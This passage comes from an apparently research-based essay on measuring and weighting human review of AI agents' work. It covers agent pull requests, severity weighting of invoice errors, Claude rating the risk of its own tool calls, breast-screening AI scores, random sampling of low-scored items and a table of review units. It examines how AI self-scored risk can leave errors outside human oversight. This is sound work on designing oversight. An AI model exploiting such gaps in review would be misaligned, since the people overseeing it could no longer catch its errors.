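People's security changes in the same projects also took longer than their other changes, with medians of 7.0 and 4.4 hours. Their security changes were merged 4 percentage points less often than their other changes, while the gap for agents was 16 points. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this difference as extra wariness of agents, but the comparison between agents and people doesn't adjust for the size of the changes. A pull request may also stay open for hours because nobody has looked at it.

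How easy a change is to review also appears to influence how reviewers handle it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 239 practitioners described how they decide whether an AI-written pull request deserves their time. They looked for a limited scope, a clear rationale, evidence beyond automated tests and someone who would take responsibility for the code after merging. They also considered the risks of the particular change, but most of their conditions concerned ease of review. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to defer, redirect, audit or reject changes that lacked these qualities. Deferring a dangerous change may keep it out of the product for a while, but it doesn't reveal what is wrong with it.

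### Objections to weighting by consequence

The severity of an error is often clear only afterwards. In the example, nobody knew that one invoice would cost $41,000 until the supplier asked for its money. But the company knew in advance how much it could lose on that payment, and a changed account number is a familiar warning sign. Aviation's levels also depend on what a failure could do, so engineers can assign them before anything fails. When nobody can predict an action's worst result, delaying the action helps. Holding a bank transfer for a day, for example, gives the company time to learn more while it can still cancel the payment.

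Some harms will still be unforeseen, and a weighting scheme can't include them. This is a reason to review some items at random and to revise the classes when a loss occurs in one that seemed safe.

Another objection is that an AI may supply the risk score, so its blind spots determine which actions people don't review. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of its own tool calls from 1 to 10, using general judgement instead of fixed criteria. Automatic cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2, while retrieving patients' medical records for users averaged 4.4. Those scores may be reasonable, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It recommends using the scores only to compare actions with one another.

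Breast screening gives a measure of the problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looks back at how two versions of the software scored scans from women who turned out to have cancer:

| Version | Screening-detected cancers with the top score | Interval cancers with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7, which MASAI used | 87.1% | 45.0% |
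| 2.1, the newer version | 93.5% | 44.5% |

Both versions gave the top score to most of the cancers that screening detected, but to fewer than half of those it missed. The update improved the first figure and left the second almost unchanged. Some interval cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time of the scan, so a low score isn't always a mistake. Still, a company that tested its risk score only on errors its reviewers had already caught would overestimate how well the score finds the errors they missed.

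A wrong score can also make the reviewer less accurate. Sánchez describes smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. But the radiologists in MASAI did not simply follow the software. They were told to call women back for more tests if their scans fell in the highest-risk 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 39 percent of these women.

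The best safeguard is to let the score add review but never reduce it to zero, and to check a random sample of low-scored items. If 300 sampled items contain no serious error, the company can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of low-scored items have one. With 100,000 low-scored actions a month, that could still leave almost 1,000 serious errors, so the sample limits the uncertainty but doesn't make the score safe. When available, simple facts such as a new account number or a payment above a limit are a better guide than the agent's own opinion.

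Small harms also add up. Each of the 20 duplicate payments in the example cost half as much as an overcharge, but together they cost twice as much as the five overcharges. If the agent charged all 900 small invoices to the wrong budget, the $50 errors would total $45,000, more than the fraud. A company that ranks its invoices one at a time by possible loss would never look at any of these small errors.

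The reply is to weigh the total loss from a repeated error instead of each case separately. A fault that costs $50 on each of 900 invoices deserves as much attention as a single $45,000 error, and it is much easier to find. A reviewer who checked 45 small invoices at random against the list of earlier payments would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 duplicates.

Finally, weights are judgements. There is no agreed way to compare the seriousness of a privacy breach, a wrongful refusal and a lost dollar, and a company can choose weights that make it look good. Counting every item equally is also a judgement, because it treats a wrong budget code as being as serious as the theft of $41,000.

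A company can test how much its result depends on the weights by changing a disputed one. If each budget error in the example led to a $1,000 tax penalty instead of $50 of extra work, the total loss would be $95,000. The share of the loss in touched tasks would fall from 71 to 54 percent, but the share visible to the reviewer would fall only from 14 to 11 percent, so the reviewer could see little of the loss under either weight.

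Where people can't agree on weights, separate figures are better than a single total. Hernström and colleagues reported that AI-supported screening found 53 more invasive cancers and 23 more that had not spread into surrounding tissue. Of those 23, 12 were high-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which are likely to become invasive, and there was no increase in low-grade ones. The researchers did not decide how many early cancers equal one dangerous one, but readers can use the separate figures to calculate a total with their own weights.

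### Choosing a unit

No single unit reflects both how often errors occur and how much they cost. The invoice company would learn more from three figures together: the share of changed bank accounts it checks, the share of money it reviews, and the errors it finds in a random sample of small invoices.

| Unit or weight | What it follows | What it misses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Reading effort | Which words matter, and what the AI left out | To estimate how long a full review would take |
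| Line | The amount of code | Short changes with large effects | To see whether reviewers keep up as changes get longer |
| Claim | Facts that a person can check | Missing facts and poor reasoning | For reports whose sources are available |
| Document | Finished texts | Parts that the reviewer skipped | For short documents with similar stakes |
| Pull request | Chances to reject a code change | Its length, and files that nobody opened | To find code that entered a project without a second person's review |
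| Agent action | Chances to stop the agent | Errors in what the agent read, and several steps combined in one action | For irreversible actions, reported separately |
| Decision | Outcomes for the people affected | Options that the agent never presented | For hiring, credit and insurance, with approvals and refusals reported separately |
| Transaction | Recorded payments and transfers | Their size, and payments that never happened | For payments of similar size |
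| Value | Money at stake | Frequent small errors, and harm that has no price | For payments of very different sizes, along with a random sample of small ones |
| Whole task | Delivered results | Which steps anyone saw | When the reviewer checks the work from start to finish |
| Contribution | Work for which a person or team is accountable | Harmful actions along the way | To test whether people understand AI-assisted research |
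| Exposure | How many people an error reaches | How badly it affects each of them | For public pages and mass messages |
| Severity class | The worst harm that people can foresee | Minor errors that add up, and unforeseen dangers | For actions that could cause serious or permanent harm |
| Predicted risk | Where a person or model expects errors | Errors that look safe | For large volumes of work, with random checks of low-scored items |
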